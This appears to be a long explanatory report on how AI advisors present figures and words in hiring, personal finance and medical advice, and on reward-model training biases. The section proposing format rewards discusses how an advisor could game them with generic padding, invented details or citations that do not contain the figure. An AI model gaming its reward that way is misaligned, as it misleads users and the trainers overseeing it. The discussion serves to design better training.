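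A model's choice can also depend on who else applied. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) tested language models for the attraction effect, which researchers have also found in human recruiters. In its usual form, people become more likely to choose Dana when a third candidate is added who is worse than Dana in every way but not worse than Lee in every way, even though this adds no information about Dana or Lee. A fixed average of ratings can't show this effect, because Dana's average doesn't depend on the other candidates. The models tested are now old, so an employer would have to repeat the test on a current one.

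Averaging several scores for the same CV would reduce noise, but not a consistent error. *BiasLab* (2026) found that models consistently favoured one side on several workplace questions, including how to regard gaps in employment. Such a bias could lower or raise every score for a candidate who took two years off to care for a parent, and the manager would see only the total. All the models also favoured AI-assisted hiring, so an employer deciding whether to adopt it shouldn't rely on an AI's opinion.

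### How recommendations change people's choices

Many employers expect a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers do, using 528 people and 1,526 screening decisions. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The study compared White candidates with similarly qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, and signalled race through names and membership of student or heritage groups.

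Participants made some decisions without help and others with recommendations that seemed to come from an AI. The researchers controlled how biased the recommendations were. They based the "moderate" bias on tests of real language models. For example, 83.5% of the moderately biased recommendations for highly paid jobs favoured White candidates over Black ones. In the "severe" version, the AI recommended candidates from only one group.

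People chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. When the AI favoured either group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. According to HR Dive, people's choices matched the AI's recommendations when its bias was moderate, and were only slightly less one-sided than the recommendations when its bias was severe.

Previous experience with hiring or with AI made no clear difference. Participants' opinions of the recommendations did matter, but some who thought them poor or unimportant were still influenced. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. This increase is encouraging, but small compared with the effect of the AI.

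The candidates were about equally good, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow an AI that recommended someone plainly unsuitable. But managers are most likely to ask for advice when candidates are close, and in those cases a human reviewer seems to be a weak safeguard.

Wilson and colleagues showed people recommendations rather than scores. A score might have less influence because it leaves the choice to the reader. It might instead have more influence because people favour whatever is presented as a number, as they did when they hired online workers for money.

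### The lawsuit over Eightfold's match scores

Eightfold AI sells software that helps large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal, rank job applicants. On 20 January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California. The case, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, concerns what applicants may know about their scores.

In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that:

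- Eightfold gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and ranks them by it.
- It draws on data that applicants never submitted, such as social media profiles, location and online activity.
- Employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a person looks at their applications.
- Applicants aren't properly told about the report, and can't see it or correct it before an employer uses it.

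The plaintiffs argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like the companies that issue credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to see and dispute such reports. National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs can win on this argument without proving that the algorithm was biased. A victory for either side would not show whether the scores are accurate.

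Eightfold denies the allegations. It told reporters that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". According to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026), the company also said that candidates can view their data and correct errors. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it makes software for employers' internal use, which the Act doesn't cover, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

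The plaintiffs also cite federal guidance from 2024 that applied the Act to algorithmic scores, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. The case has moved to federal court, where it was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). On 1 October, Mills still described the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), and there seem to be no reports of a ruling since. No court has found that Eightfold did anything wrong.

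The complaint also quotes Eightfold as saying that the score measures how well a candidate matches a particular job, and isn't a grade for the person. The company says it trained the system on real outcomes, such as which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs. A model could predict those outcomes well by learning whom employers tend to choose rather than who does the job well. Kuncel and colleagues' formulas, by contrast, predicted how well people performed once hired.

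The plaintiffs also allege that the score includes "hireability", the likelihood that the candidate would join a company like the employer. If so, a candidate could lose points for seeming likely to turn the job down. A manager who sees 3.5 next to 4.0 couldn't tell whether the half-point difference reflects skill or the estimated likelihood of joining.

### What to give a hiring manager

When a manager pastes in two CVs and asks for scores, the advisor can list what each CV shows and doesn't show about the traits the job needs. For Dana and Lee, it might say that both have led a team, that only Lee mentions the product, and that neither CV shows how they treat difficult customers. The advisor can then draft interview questions and a description of each rating.

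The advisor should also avoid naming a favourite at this stage. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose even-handedly without AI, so it seems wise for the manager to rate the candidates before seeing the advisor's view. The advisor can't easily ignore a name at the top of a CV, so the manager should remove names and memberships that reveal race before pasting in the CV. A company that screens many applicants can also submit the same CV several times, and again under different names, to see whether the result changes.

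After the interviews, the advisor could write:

> "Dana did better with difficult customers (5 to 3). Dana described lending a customer a spare device during a delayed repair, then phoning to check that it worked. Lee did better on product knowledge (5 to 2), solving 9 of the 10 problems in your test, while Dana solved 4. Dana did slightly better on training new staff (4 to 3), but you have only their own accounts of that. I haven't added up the ratings, because you didn't set the weights beforehand and a small change in them would reverse the order. You also don't know yet how either of them would get on with the current team, or whether they'd stay. References might help with both. How long would it take to teach Dana the product?"

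The evidence beside each rating lets the manager check the rating, and lets a candidate who asks for feedback correct a mistake. The answer to the question at the end might be a good reason to change the weights. For example, if a new hire can learn the product in three weeks, product knowledge should count for less than a skill that takes years to learn.

If an AI refuses to give a total, the manager may fall back on an overall impression, which is less accurate. A total is justified if the employer has validated it by comparing earlier candidates' totals with how they later performed in the same job. An employer needs records on about 85 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and a small firm may never have that many. The records should also come from different people than those used to set the weights.

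Small firms can still use the general research. If they use structured interviews or tests, rate every candidate on the same scales, and fix the weights in advance, a simple average is a reasonable way to reduce 40 applicants to five. The advisor should call it an average of the interviewers' ratings, not a prediction of success, and treat small differences as ties. It shouldn't calculate this average from CVs alone.

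For the final choice, Kuncel and colleagues suggest starting from the formula's result and allowing limited adjustments, with a written reason for each. An advisor can help by asking for the reason before the manager overrules the ratings. A report such as "Lee's former manager told us about missed shifts" is new evidence, and the employer can later check whether such reasons led to better hires. Impressions like "Dana just feels right" made the experts in those studies less accurate than an average.

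## Advising on personal finance

In personal finance, nearly everything has a figure, including fees, interest rates, past returns and tax, whereas a hiring manager often has no number for the trait that matters most. So many exact figures make it easy to overlook the few things without one: how well the user sleeps when markets fall, whether a parent may soon need help, and whether the user could afford to leave a bad job.

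Leaving out figures can cost users a lot of money. Suppose a user invests $100,000 for 30 years at 6% a year before fees. A fund with a yearly fee of 0.2% would leave the user with about $543,000, and one with a fee of 1.2% would leave about $408,000. An advisor that only calls the second fund "slightly more expensive" hides a difference of $135,000. It should state fees in every comparison, in dollars over the whole period.

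Like company culture, the freedom to leave a job is partly measurable. A user who spends $3,000 a month and has $30,000 in savings could live for ten months without a salary.

### What an 82% success rate hides

A retirement simulation draws a random return for each year and updates the user's savings:

next year's savings = (this year's savings − spending) × (1 + return)

The tool repeats this until the plan ends or the money runs out, then starts again with new random returns. For example, a retiree has $800,000 and plans to spend $32,400 a year ($2,700 a month), rising with inflation, for 30 years. The tool assumes that returns average 4% a year above inflation and typically vary by 10 percentage points from year to year. The money lasts in 820 of 1,000 simulated paths, so the tool reports 82% success.

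Another 1,000 paths could easily give 80% or 84% by chance. The assumed return matters much more:

| Average return above inflation | Paths in which the money lasts |
|---|---|
| 3% | About 67% |
| 4% | 82% |
| 5% | About 92% |

These and the following results come from a formula that approximates the simulation, so they may be off by a point or two. Nobody knows the average return of the next 30 years to within one percentage point, so even "82%" is falsely precise. A yearly fee of 1% has the same effect as a return one point lower, so a tool that ignores fees could show 82% when its assumptions imply 67% with the fee included.

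The percentage also doesn't show when the money runs out. Of the 180 failing paths, about 10 fail in the first 20 years, 60 in the next five and 110 in the last five. For someone who retires at 65, nearly all of these shortfalls would come after age 85. Running out in year 28 leaves a retiree two or three years of spending short, compared with about twelve for running out in year 18, yet both count as one failure. The count is also the same whether or not a state pension would cover most of the bills.

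Modest spending cuts would prevent many of the failures. If the retiree cuts spending by 10%, or $270 a month, from the start, the money lasts in about 91% of paths. Many retirees could also wait and cut back only if markets do badly. Advisor Perspectives' *The Problems with Monte Carlo are in Your Mind* (2023) points out that simulations often assume fixed spending, partly because it is easier to compute, and that this assumption produces unrealistic results.

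The score from these simulations is useful for comparing plans under the same assumptions. Here it shows that spending $270 less a month helps about as much as an extra percentage point of return, and the retiree can control only the spending. Income Lab, which sells planning software, accepts the mathematics but goes too far in calling the use of these simulations in financial planning "conceptually bankrupt" because the score doesn't show how large a shortfall would be or when to change the plan.

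### How clients read the percentage

Tharp, a financial-planning researcher writing for the industry site Kitces.com, argues that even a 95% chance of success is hard to interpret, since nobody wants to be in the other 5%. In ThinkAdvisor's *To change your clients view of retirement stop using this phrase* (2025), the planning experts Michael Kitces and Michael Finke similarly warn that the same plan can feel very different depending on how a human adviser frames it. They say advisers shouldn't show the result without explaining what success and failure mean.

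AdviserVoice's *Probability is power but numbers alone can’t change behaviour* (2017) concludes that investors don't fully appreciate the difference between 80% and 95%, but the research it cites doesn't support this. In that research, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people gave a 95% chance a weight of only 79%. The formula that Kahneman and Tversky fitted to their data gives an 80% chance a weight of about 61%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 18. If the formula applies to retirement plans, clients will be too pessimistic about both figures and will overvalue an increase from 80% to 95%.

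That assumption is very uncertain, because the formula comes from choices between gambles. No experiment seems to have tested how retirees respond to different ways of presenting a simulation. Until one does, the medical evidence is the best guide, and it favours giving counts of people and stating both outcomes. An advisor could write: "In 82 of 100 simulated futures your money lasts 30 years. In the other 18 you'd have to cut back at some point, usually after 85, or you'd run out."

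### Scores for attitude to risk

Human advisers and investment websites commonly ask clients to rate their willingness to take financial risks, and use the answer to decide how much to put into stocks. This score measures a feeling and leaves out the client's capacity for risk, which depends on facts such as income, savings and when the client will need the money. Someone who enjoys risk but needs the money for a house deposit next year has little capacity for risk. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), stated risk tolerance dominates the allocations that language models recommend, and the models fail to combine it properly with age, income and time horizon.

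Relying on the rating matters more because people don't answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 to choose one of four levels of risk. In 2009, 41% chose a different level than they had in 2007. The researchers gave seven current models the profiles of 800 of these households twice, changing only the risk answer.

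Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For a user with $200,000, that is $48,000 to $70,000. Repeating the same prompt moved the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. An advisor can therefore pass a test that repeats the same prompt and still give advice that depends on the user's mood that day.

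Bakshi and colleagues also calculated how much of an unusual answer an advisor should believe. The share is

(*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and wealth can predict. Here that is (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33. If a client's answer is one level above what their circumstances suggest, the best estimate of their real attitude is only a third of a level above. Some people may really have changed their minds during the 2008 financial crisis, which would make this discount too large. But in a European study with a six-month gap and no crisis, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.54.

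Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had a bad side effect. The models raised their recommended stock holding from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any risk. Asking the client a clarifying question worked better. When the client then corrected the answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a change. The replies came from a script, so real users may not correct themselves as neatly. Still, asking takes little effort and leaves the decision with the user.

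### The risk number on a fund

European investment funds also have key information documents that rate their risk from 1 (lowest) to 7, mostly by how much the fund's value has fluctuated. Under the EU's 2017 technical rules, yearly volatility between 5% and 12% puts a fund in market-risk class 3, and volatility between 12% and 20% puts it in class 4. A fund at 12.1% is therefore in the same class as one at 19.9% but not one at 11.9%. The score also can't show whether a fall in the fund's value would force this user to postpone retirement.

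The UK is replacing its version with a score from 1 to 10. Burness Paull's *CCI final rules* explains that the new score, called "risk and return", measures volatility over ten years instead of five. Linklaters' *The FCA finalises the CCI disclosure framework* adds that products that are hard to sell quickly must generally score at least one point higher. A 4 on a new UK document will not mean the same as a 4 on an EU one, so an advisor comparing funds across the two systems should compare volatility and costs directly.

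There is little evidence on how these scores affect what people buy. Quantification fixation suggests that investors would give them too much weight, but many investors may never see them. According to Freshfields' *FCA publishes its final rules for Consumer Composite Investments*, the UK regulator believes consumers don't usually read the documents that contain them. An AI advisor that includes the scores in every fund comparison could give them more influence than they have in those documents.

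### What the rules on projections require

Regulators have long worried about figures for returns that nobody has earned yet. Their rules depend on who is showing the figure.

| Who shows it | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| US brokers | No projected performance or target returns in communications, with exceptions. Interactive simulation tools may show how likely various outcomes are if they explain their method, limits and key assumptions, and say that the results are hypothetical and may vary. |
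| US investment advisers | Advertisements may show hypothetical performance if the firm has policies to make it relevant to the intended audience, and explains the assumptions, risks and limits. |
| EU investment firms | Forecasts need reasonable assumptions backed by objective data, good and bad scenarios, the effect of fees, and a prominent warning. They can't rest on simulated past performance. |
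| UK investment firms | Similar rules to the EU's, which the UK kept after leaving. |

The US rule for brokers may soon change. FINRA (2026), which oversees brokers, has proposed letting them show projections under certain conditions. Sidley's *FINRA Proposes to Permit Projected Performance and Targeted Returns in Member Communications* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to bring the rule closer to the one for investment advisers. FINRA later amended the proposal to require firms to keep records of where each projection came from. Comments closed on July 28, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026), and there seem to be no reports of a final decision.

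General-purpose assistants mostly fall outside these rules, because FINRA's rules bind its member firms and the European rules bind investment firms. A broker that builds an advisor on the same model as a general-purpose assistant would have to follow them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, but that a tool set up to give financial advice probably would be. It is less clear whether a general chatbot with a dedicated finance feature would be regulated. In the FCA's July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

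The lawyer Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA in July 2026, acknowledges that personalised recommendations from a chatbot can resemble regulated advice, and recommends examining the regulatory boundary within three to six months. It also reports that regulated firms complain that they can't offer similar personal support. Only about 9% of UK consumers get regulated financial advice, so restricting chatbots could leave many people with no advice.

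In October, the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports. Users could learn from a disclaimer that they have less protection than they think, but not what return a projection assumes. An advisor can give the assumptions, the fees and a bad scenario even if no rule requires it.

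### How well models advise

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that models' advice broadly agrees with life-cycle theory, economists' account of how people should save and invest at different ages, but varies with users' gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. *One Size Fits None* is less favourable, concluding that current models are probably unsuitable as financial advisors. Both could be right, since advice can be sensible on average and still neglect one person's circumstances.

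In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could discover those circumstances. Participants played one of three investors, each described in a short story, and the model interviewed them about their preferences. Participants then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked the stocks. The researchers correlated each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same investor. A negative correlation means the two rankings tend to run in opposite directions.

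The model captured 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. It did nearly as well as the expert with two of the investors but captured only 53% of the risk-taking investor's preferences, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Some participants confused financial terms or contradicted themselves, and the model sometimes made up preferences.

| What the advisor knew about the investor | Agreement with the expert's ranking |
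|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Preferences from the interview | 0.31 |
| Same, when it had captured more than half of them | 0.48 |
| Same, when it had not | −0.23 |

A bad interview was thus worse than no interview. Participants couldn't tell the difference, and rated the advisor that had their preferences about the same on trust and satisfaction as the one that had no information about them.

Takayanagi and colleagues also gave the model two personalities. People who consulted the extroverted version agreed less with the expert than those who consulted the conscientious one (0.12 against 0.26), but were more eager to use it again (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7). The extroverted version emphasized the stocks' strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks. The gap in agreement could be due to chance, because the comparison included only about 30 people and each ranking covered four stocks. The model,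 Llama-3.1 8B, is also small and old. The participants' failure to notice bad advice is more likely to hold for newer models, because it comes from people's limited knowledge of investing.

An advisor can reduce the risk of a bad interview by repeating what it has understood in plain words before recommending anything: "You want regular income, and you'd sell if the investment fell by a fifth. Is that right?"

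### Repay the mortgage early or invest?

A user has $30,000 beyond their emergency savings and owes $200,000 on a mortgage with 20 years left at a fixed 5.5%. They mention that they're tired of their job and that their mother may need help soon. A poor answer might be:

> "Stocks have historically returned around 10% a year and your mortgage costs 5.5%, so investing is the better choice. With a risk tolerance of 7/10, you could put 80% in stocks. But being debt-free can offer peace of mind."

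This compares an uncertain return with a certain one as if they were the same kind of number. It also omits fees and ignores the job and the mother. A better answer would be:

> "Financially, the mortgage and a stock fund are about even, so the choice depends on what you want the money for. If you put $30,000 into the mortgage and keep up your payments, you'll owe about $52,000 less in ten years and finish nearly five years early. That's certain, but it's worth checking whether your lender charges a penalty. In a stock fund with a 0.2% fee, you'd have about a 50 in 100 chance of doing better than that. The middle half of outcomes runs from $38,000 to $71,000, and in about 12 of 100 you'd have less than you put in. I'm assuming stocks return 7% a year on average before fees. If they return 5%, your chance of beating the mortgage falls to about 34 in 100, and if they return 9%, it rises to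 66. With a 1.2% fee and a 7% return, it would be about 42. I've left out tax, which depends on the type of account. You could sell the fund if you left your job or your mother needed help, though perhaps at a loss. Money you've put into the mortgage is hard to get back, and your monthly payment would usually stay the same until the loan ends. How soon might you want to leave your job? And if the $30,000 became $20,000 next year, what would you do?"

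The second-to-last question is about capacity for risk, and the last replaces the risk score with an event the user can imagine. If the user wants to resign within two years, neither option suits them well, so the advisor should suggest a savings account, even though its interest rate would probably be lower than the mortgage's.

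## Training an advisor to choose its format

A developer can put instructions about format in an advisor's prompt, but many of its writing habits come from training. Developers usually train assistants partly on ratings of their answers, so a format that raters like can spread whether or not it helps users decide. The process has three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one.
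2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).
3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters picked the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would give lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. An assistant trained with that reward model would get the bonus every time it wrote a list, so it could learn to use lists in nearly every answer, even though raters preferred them in only about two out of three of these pairs.

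### What raters and reward models favour

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested what reward models respond to by rewriting answers so that ideally only one feature changed, then comparing the models' choices with people's. The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly agreed. But the models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon, and in more than half of those that tested vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Raters in the training data had picked the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time, so the reward models seem to have exaggerated a slight preference.

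Reward models also favour confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave the same answer either a high confidence rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the version with the high rating, even for answers that raters had rejected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that all five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was worded with doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

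This may come from human raters' dislike of hedges, which *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found in their ratings. The raters chose plain text slightly more often than emphatic certainty. Gaertig and Simmons's participants similarly disliked "not sure" but accepted ranges. If raters treat chatbots the same way, an advisor could express doubt as a range without losing reward, though no one seems to have tested this.

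Some developers replace human raters with language models that act as judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports how well different attributes predict a judge's choice. The more specific answer won about 64% of the time, the more assertive one 65% and the longer one 59%. Answers with more depth won about 65% of the time, as did answers with more breadth, which may explain how judges can favor both specific answers and vague ones that cover a lot of ground.

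Correcting such a preference can create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, scored long correct answers so low that they more often chose a wrong one. A developer who penalised figures to counter quantification fixation might produce an advisor that omits survival times.

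None of these studies isolates the effect of giving a factor as a number. That would require showing raters the same answer twice, with survival given once in months and once in equally informative words. Leng and colleagues varied the size of a confidence figure but didn't compare it with a word. Warren and colleagues compared a percentage with a label, and people rated the answers as almost equally accurate (3.66 out of 5 for both), but the percentage and label described the chatbot's confidence rather than a factor in a decision.

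In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested the effect of figures more directly, although their models weighed sources instead of rating answers. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as how many customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimates. A source that disagreed with the other three had much more influence if it described a plausible method, and more still if it added statistics. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

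One of the impossible statistics was a 95% interval from 74.97% to 75.03% for a sample of 2,400 customers. The usual formula gives about 73.3% to 76.7%. The models nearly always detected this error when they checked the claim by itself, so a model that judges whole answers may reward false statistics that it could have detected.

Human raters have a different weakness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot from contextual cues. In their data, excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who spends a minute comparing two answers about cancer treatment won't experience the consequences of either treatment, and may prefer the answer with more figures because it is easier to judge, which would introduce quantification fixation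 into the training data.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Several methods reward an advisor for stating its confidence honestly. Leng and colleagues' simplest one changes how the reward is calculated:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average *r*) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence rating, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 2.8. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but 0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.1. This method improved calibration in two models and needs no answer key. However, it treats the reward model's score as the measure of correctness, so an advisor could learn to state high confidence in any answer that the reward model scores highly, even a wrong one.

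Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use questions with known answers instead. Training for correctness alone gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. For example, an advisor tells a patient that the insurer covers treatment B, and answers like this are right 60% of the time.

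| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest figure earns the most. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so training rewards honesty. The remaining term, *p*², grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right, so training also rewards accuracy.

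With the squared-error penalty, an advisor that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence scores 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt. A common alternative to the squared error uses the logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the honest attempt would average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the advisor would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would still score 0.

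Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that came with paragraphs, but often removed the ones it needed to answer. After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the new reward reduced the gap from 46 points to 21, which still left the model far from calibrated.

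This method needs one answer and one confidence figure, whereas advisors write paragraphs. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a paragraph by its effect on a reader:

1. The model writes a paragraph about a topic.
2. A reader gets a question on that topic and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers.
3. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A reader who gave it 60% earns the model −0.51, and one who gave it 1% earns −4.61.

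The logarithm is safe here because a paragraph that leads the reader to a wrong answer always lowers the reward. Before this training, the model learns to express doubt from summaries of its own drafts. If 90% of the drafts name one band and 5% another, the summary reflects that split. The trained model was much better calibrated than one trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. This held for human readers, whom the researchers had told to ignore what they already knew. In tests with simulated readers, it also held for biomedical questions, which the training hadn't covered.

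Band and colleagues' reward lets the model write "75%", "I am certain" or a list of possibilities, and is higher for whichever gives the reader a better forecast. This makes it the most promising of these methods for teaching an advisor to choose between figures and words. But the reader during training is also a model, and models and people differ on what "possible" means, so an advisor could learn phrases that only another model interprets correctly.

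Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, have the more modest aim of making the confidence expressed in an answer match the model's own. They sample ten answers to each question and measure what share of the others are compatible with each one. They add a matching phrase, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and train the model on the results. Their score is 1 if the phrases match the model's consistency perfectly and 0.5 if they are unrelated to it. One model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 with phrases woven into the answer, and to 0.81 with numbers. On two other sets of questions, the scores for words and numbers were within 0.02 of each other.

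Eikema and colleagues conclude that neither form is much harder to learn. But the numbers came from an extra component attached to the model, not from text it wrote, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can learn to write "70%" as reliably as "likely". The phrases could also be odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. On the main set of questions, it described about 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Only about 22% of its answers were right, so the doubt was justified, but "I don't know" would have been clearer. The training will also teach a model to call a mistake certain if it makes the same mistake every time.

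### What these rewards leave out

All these methods train an advisor to state probabilities well, but not to balance measured factors against unmeasured ones. Suppose an advisor tells the cancer patient, "I'm 95% sure that median survival was 14 months on A and 11 on B," and says nothing else. If it is right, Damani and colleagues' rule gives it a reward of 0.9975 out of 1. Describing daily life on B wouldn't add to the reward, because there is no answer key to check the description against.

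A trainer could extend Band and colleagues' method slightly by asking the reader how many days a week patients on B were free of nausea and hospital visits, since somebody counted those days. But the question of how much a good day is worth to this patient has no correct answer to score against. When Band and colleagues tested their model on biographies, they removed subjective claims before scoring the rest. That makes sense in a test of accuracy, but in advice, subjective claims are often the ones about unmeasured factors. A reader who forecasts every fact correctly could also still give the months too much weight.

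### Three proposals for rewarding format

The following objectives are proposals, and nobody seems to have reported training an advisor on them. A developer would have to combine them with a reward for accuracy.

The trainer can penalise the advisor when swapping formats changes users' choices. To do this, the trainer writes two versions of an answer with the same facts. One gives the first factor as a figure and the second in words, and the other does the reverse. Each simulated user reads one version and then chooses, and the advisor loses reward in proportion to the difference between the two groups' choices. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on promoting one of two engineers, that difference was 22.4 points.

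An advisor could remove the gap by recommending one engineer so strongly that 95% of users choose that person in both versions, or by being so vague that the figure no longer affects anyone. The trainer would therefore have to test whether users understood the facts and whether users with different priorities still chose differently. The trainer also can't swap a number for a description when a factor has no number. If the users are simulated, they may not be swayed by figures as much as people are.

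Existing work on reward models offers two ways to build such a penalty. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs to the training data in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. This cut disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the bias against hedging, but a bias towards flattery could not be corrected so simply. A preference for digits might be simple enough to remove this way, but subtraction probably can't set the right balance between two factors, because that balance depends on the user.

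A trainer could reward the advisor for mentioning important factors that have no figure, and have a judge check each answer for them. The easiest way to game this is to end every answer with "Also consider your quality of life, family, values and peace of mind." This is a serious risk because reward models prefer many broad claims, so the judge might score the padding highly. A stricter judge would give credit only if the answer describes how the options differ on a factor that matters to this user. The trainer could test that as Band and colleagues do, by asking a reader, "On which treatment would the patient spend more days in hospital?" The advisor could still invent vivid details, so someone would have to check the descriptions against the evidence.

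Rewarding figures that have a source would discourage invented scores like ChatGPT's heart grades, but an advisor could attach a real source that doesn't contain the figure. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), AI judges favoured answers with more diverse citations by 5 to 8 percentage points, although they couldn't look up the sources. People are somewhat harder to fool. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), they trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations didn't raise trust further, and random citations lowered it.

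Telling the judge to be sceptical isn't enough. When Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist of the exact statistical checks, some trusted impossible statistics less, but they also trusted valid ones less. A separate checker that receives one figure at a time, along with its source, should work better. It would still miss some errors, because the models rarely detected a *p*-value too small for the study's design even when it was shown alone.

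A reward for each sourced figure would also encourage the advisor to add figures, which could crowd out the unmeasured factors further. A better method would subtract reward when the advisor gives a figure without a source or leaves out an important figure it could have found. The trainer would then need a list of important figures for each practice question. In medicine, specialists could compile this list from trials and guidelines, but it would be harder to compile for a question such as which of two job offers to accept.

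### What developers' written rules say

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and can use them in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version, including "Express uncertainty", "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't be sycophantic", and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Another is an instruction to avoid "factual, reasoning, and formatting errors".

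None of these headings covers when an advisor should use a figure and when it should use a description. An advisor could follow "Express uncertainty" by saying "13 in 100", "8 to 21 in 100" or "uncommon". A broken table might violate a rule against formatting errors, but an exact survival time beside a vague sentence about daily life would not, because it contains no error. The heading about assumptions and questions is the most useful here because it supports asking what the user cares about.

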